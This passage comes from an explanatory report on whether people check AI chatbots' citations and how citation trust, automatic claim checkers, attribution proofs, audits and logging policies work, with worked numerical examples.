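| Ding and colleagues | Cited answers where the person moved the mouse over a citation | 9.8% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Click rate for ChatGPT, the highest of the nine | About 12% |
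| He and Liu | Times a person opened a source, with about 26 citations shown | 1.2 to 4.5, depending on page layout |

Some of these figures understate how often people check claims. Pew tracked only the first three links in each summary, and many searches don't matter enough to check. In Asta, clicking a citation opens a card with an excerpt from the paper, so a reader can check a claim without opening the paper. Clicks on this evidence rose by 27% between a user's first and fourth queries.

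In the essay experiment, one layout showed source details when the mouse passed over a citation. People using it opened a source 1.2 times on average but put 5.4 citations in their essays, so they can't have opened most of the sources they cited.

People say they check sources more often than the logs show. In a survey across 27 markets, Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of all respondents say they often or always click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% use chatbots for news, so that is roughly four in ten of those users. The institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds better. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower figure from a UK study for a publishers' association, in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least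 one media link. Publishers have an interest in this question because they lose visitors when people don't click.

Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. For instance, it might name French Guiana instead of Suriname as the country with the most forest per person. A browser extension recorded every page the participants visited. Some always checked and others never did, and the choice depended mainly on attitudes they already held, such as their trust in chatbots. They earned ten pence per question answered, so they had little to gain from checking.

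Users sometimes question an answer in the chat itself. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a model to classify 489,283 user replies in saved conversations. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of their replies asked for support or disputed it. This figure excludes users who read the answer and left without replying. In the same sample, 31.9% of answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The saved conversations may have lost some links that users could see.

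Opening one or two links is also a weak test. If 10 of a report's 40 citations are bad and a reader opens two at random, there is a 56% chance that both are fine.

### Whether citations raise trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 4,927 US adults rated AI-written answers to questions about topics such as gun control and vaccines. Reference links raised trust as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics (inflation policy, police oversight, and jobs replaced by AI), although splitting the data nine ways makes real effects easier to miss.

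Ding and colleagues also found that random citations, taken from another participant's question and unrelated to the answer, still raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it. An address about an unrelated subject may look wrong at once, while an invented one can look plausible.

When people had checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, about the same as answers without citations (7.73). So the extra trust from citations may disappear once someone checks one, though the people who checked may have been more doubtful to begin with.

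A warning system can raise trust too. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals edited scripts with an AI assistant that quoted from research documents. In one version, colored underlines showed how well each quote matched its source. With the underlines, trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale, and the number of times people hovered over a citation or underline rose sixfold.

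That increase is less impressive than it sounds because nearly 95% of the mouse movements in the new version were over the underlines, which the old version didn't have. The averages imply that movements over the ordinary citation markers fell from about 90 to 30 across all participants. People opened slightly more source documents, but the difference could be due to chance.

### What an automatic checker catches

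Software can check every sentence, including those that readers wouldn't check themselves. Suppose a report has 200 cited sentences, 50 of which are unsupported, and a checker correctly classifies 80% of the supported sentences and 80% of the unsupported ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

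A person who reviews the 70 flagged sentences reads about a third of the report and finds 40 of its 50 unsupported sentences. Only 57% of the flags are correct, and the other 10 unsupported sentences are left unflagged, which implies that they are supported.

The same checker becomes less useful as models improve. If only 10 of the 200 sentences are unsupported, it flags 8 of them along with 38 supported ones, so 17% of its flags are correct. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong will probably start to ignore its flags.

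The share of flagged sentences is also a poor estimate of the error rate. Here it is 35%, while the true rate is 25%. Someone who knows how often the checker catches bad sentences and how often it flags good ones can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.25

Finding those two rates means checking a sample by hand.

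An accuracy of 80% is realistic, as automatic judges agreed with people 81% of the time in Wang and colleagues' study and 76% in Hirsch and colleagues'. But overall agreement can be misleading, because a checker that passed every sentence in the example would be right 75% of the time without catching any errors.

Checking quotations is much easier, because software only has to compare strings of text. The matcher that Xu and colleagues used for their underlines flagged 84 of 1,340 quotes, and a manual review found that 79 of those quotes were wrong. The researchers didn't review the other 1,256, so nobody knows how many bad quotes the matcher missed.

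### When the model and its checker make the same mistakes

Adding a second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 20% of the 50 unsupported sentences and their errors are independent, about 2 sentences get past both. If they miss the same sentences, 10 get past both, and the checkers' agreement makes those 10 look more reliable. The same problem arises when a model and its checker learned from much the same text. A checker that does well on one model's errors may therefore do worse on the errors of a model that resembles the checker.

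Memory is one likely cause. If a model ignores its source and gives a film's release year from memory, as in Abbas and colleagues' test, a checker that has memorized the same year might accept the sentence even though the cited passage gives a different year.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI system tended to answer more accurately, while ordinary web search made no clear difference. This is encouraging for checking one model with another, but the experimenters had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers themselves, so a second system had no particular reason to repeat them. It could easily be more likely to repeat errors that a model makes on its own.

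The least independent way to check a chatbot's claim is to ask the same chatbot. According to the Reuters Institute, about a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable.

### Proving that an attribution is right

Outsiders can open a cited page, but they can rarely check a developer's account of which training data influenced a model's output. The most direct methods of measuring that influence retrain the model many times on different subsets of its data. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) cites a study that trained three million small networks to attribute predictions on one standard set of small images. The paper proposes a way for an outsider to verify attributions with far less computation.

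Suppose there are *N* training documents. For any subset of them, let *x*ᵢ be 1 if document *i* is included and −1 if it isn't, and let *f*(*x*) be the model's output after training on that subset. The developer provides a score *a*ᵢ for each document, which should predict the output:

*f*(*x*) ≈ *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ

An outsider could train models on a few random subsets and measure the average squared error of these predictions. The number of models needed depends on the precision required, not on *N*. But this doesn't catch every cheat, such as a developer who has to pay data owners in proportion to their scores and secretly halves all the scores.

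Suppose two documents have true scores of 0.6 and 0.4, each is included half the time, and these scores predict the output perfectly. If the developer reports halved scores of 0.3 and 0.2, the average squared error is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. An outsider who measures 0.13 can't tell whether the developer cheated or the model's output is hard to predict.

The outsider therefore also needs to know the lowest error that any set of scores could achieve. The outsider can estimate this one number without working out all *N* scores, and accepts the developer's scores if their error is within some tolerance ε of the best possible. In a simple version of the procedure, the number of models the outsider has to train grows as 1/ε³.

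Karchmer and colleagues reduce this to 1/ε² by having the developer do part of the work while the outsider spot-checks it. Ignoring constants, a tolerance of 0.1 then takes about 100 models instead of 1,000. A developer that cheats will either get caught or still supply nearly optimal scores, except with a small probability that the outsider can choose. This holds however much computing power the developer has.

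The outsider still needs the training data and enough computing power to train the model many times, which rules out today's largest models. The guarantee also covers only the total error, not each document's score. Suppose a million documents each have a true score of 0.0001. Replacing every score with zero raises the average squared error by only 1,000,000 × 0.0001² = 0.01. A developer could claim that no document had any influence and still pass at a tolerance of 0.01, even after the outsider trained about 10,000 models to check. Influence in language models is often spread this thinly, so the method is better suited to small fine-tuning datasets where a few examples matter a lot.

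A proof also can't settle what to measure. Both sides have to agree beforehand on the training set, the model design and the output they want to explain. Without such an agreement, either side can try several attribution methods and report the one that favors it, because different types of method often disagree. Suppose a publisher claims that its articles caused an answer, and each of four independent methods has a 20% chance of ranking them highly by luck. If the publisher tries all four, there is a 59% chance that at least one will rank them highly. The developer could likewise look for a method that ranks the articles low.

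The two sides could prevent this by naming the method before anyone sees the results. They could also report several methods together, which fits Schoenegger and Roth's suggestion that only a combination may fully describe how the data influenced a model.

### Quotations, audits or logs

An organization that relies on model answers could require quotations wherever mistakes would be serious. Readers verify quotations faster than rewritten text. Participants interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of how to indicate whether a chatbot is right, suggested that excerpts from the source would make checking easier. But quoted answers can be long-winded or leave the reader to draw the conclusion, and accurate quotes can mislead if the model leaves out a page that contradicts them.

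This policy works only if software inserts the quotes or checks them. The model in Xu and colleagues' study had instructions to quote word for word, and it still invented at least 37 quotes and attributed another 36 to the wrong source.

Another policy is to let models synthesize freely and have people audit a random sample of the results. This keeps the answers people find most useful and takes little work. If a quarter of all sentences are unsupported, a sample of 200 will usually estimate that share to within about 6 percentage points, whether the model wrote ten thousand sentences or a billion.

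An audit describes the average answer, though, and doesn't help the person who received a bad one. It is also likely to miss rare but dangerous errors. If one sentence in a thousand is dangerous, a random sample of 200 sentences has an 82% chance of containing none. Auditors could sample medical and legal answers more heavily, but they would have to decide in advance which answers are most likely to be dangerous.

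A third option is to make developers keep logs of the documents and steps behind each answer. Singha Roy and colleagues counted how many of the cited pages most research agents had opened. They could not do this for Gemini Deep Research because its API returns only the finished report and its links, but a logging requirement would make the count possible.

A list of opened pages would not be enough. In QUEST, another agent they studied, a separate model reads each page and passes on only an extract and a short summary. The log would need to contain the text each component received, as in Hirsch and colleagues' tests. Such logs would be large and could include users' private questions and copyrighted pages, so someone would have to decide who may read them.

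Logging is the only one of these policies that helps explain why a model gave an answer. But to find out whether a logged document affected the answer, an investigator has to rerun the same model without it. Developers would therefore have to keep old versions of their models available for as long as anyone might want to investigate those versions' answers.
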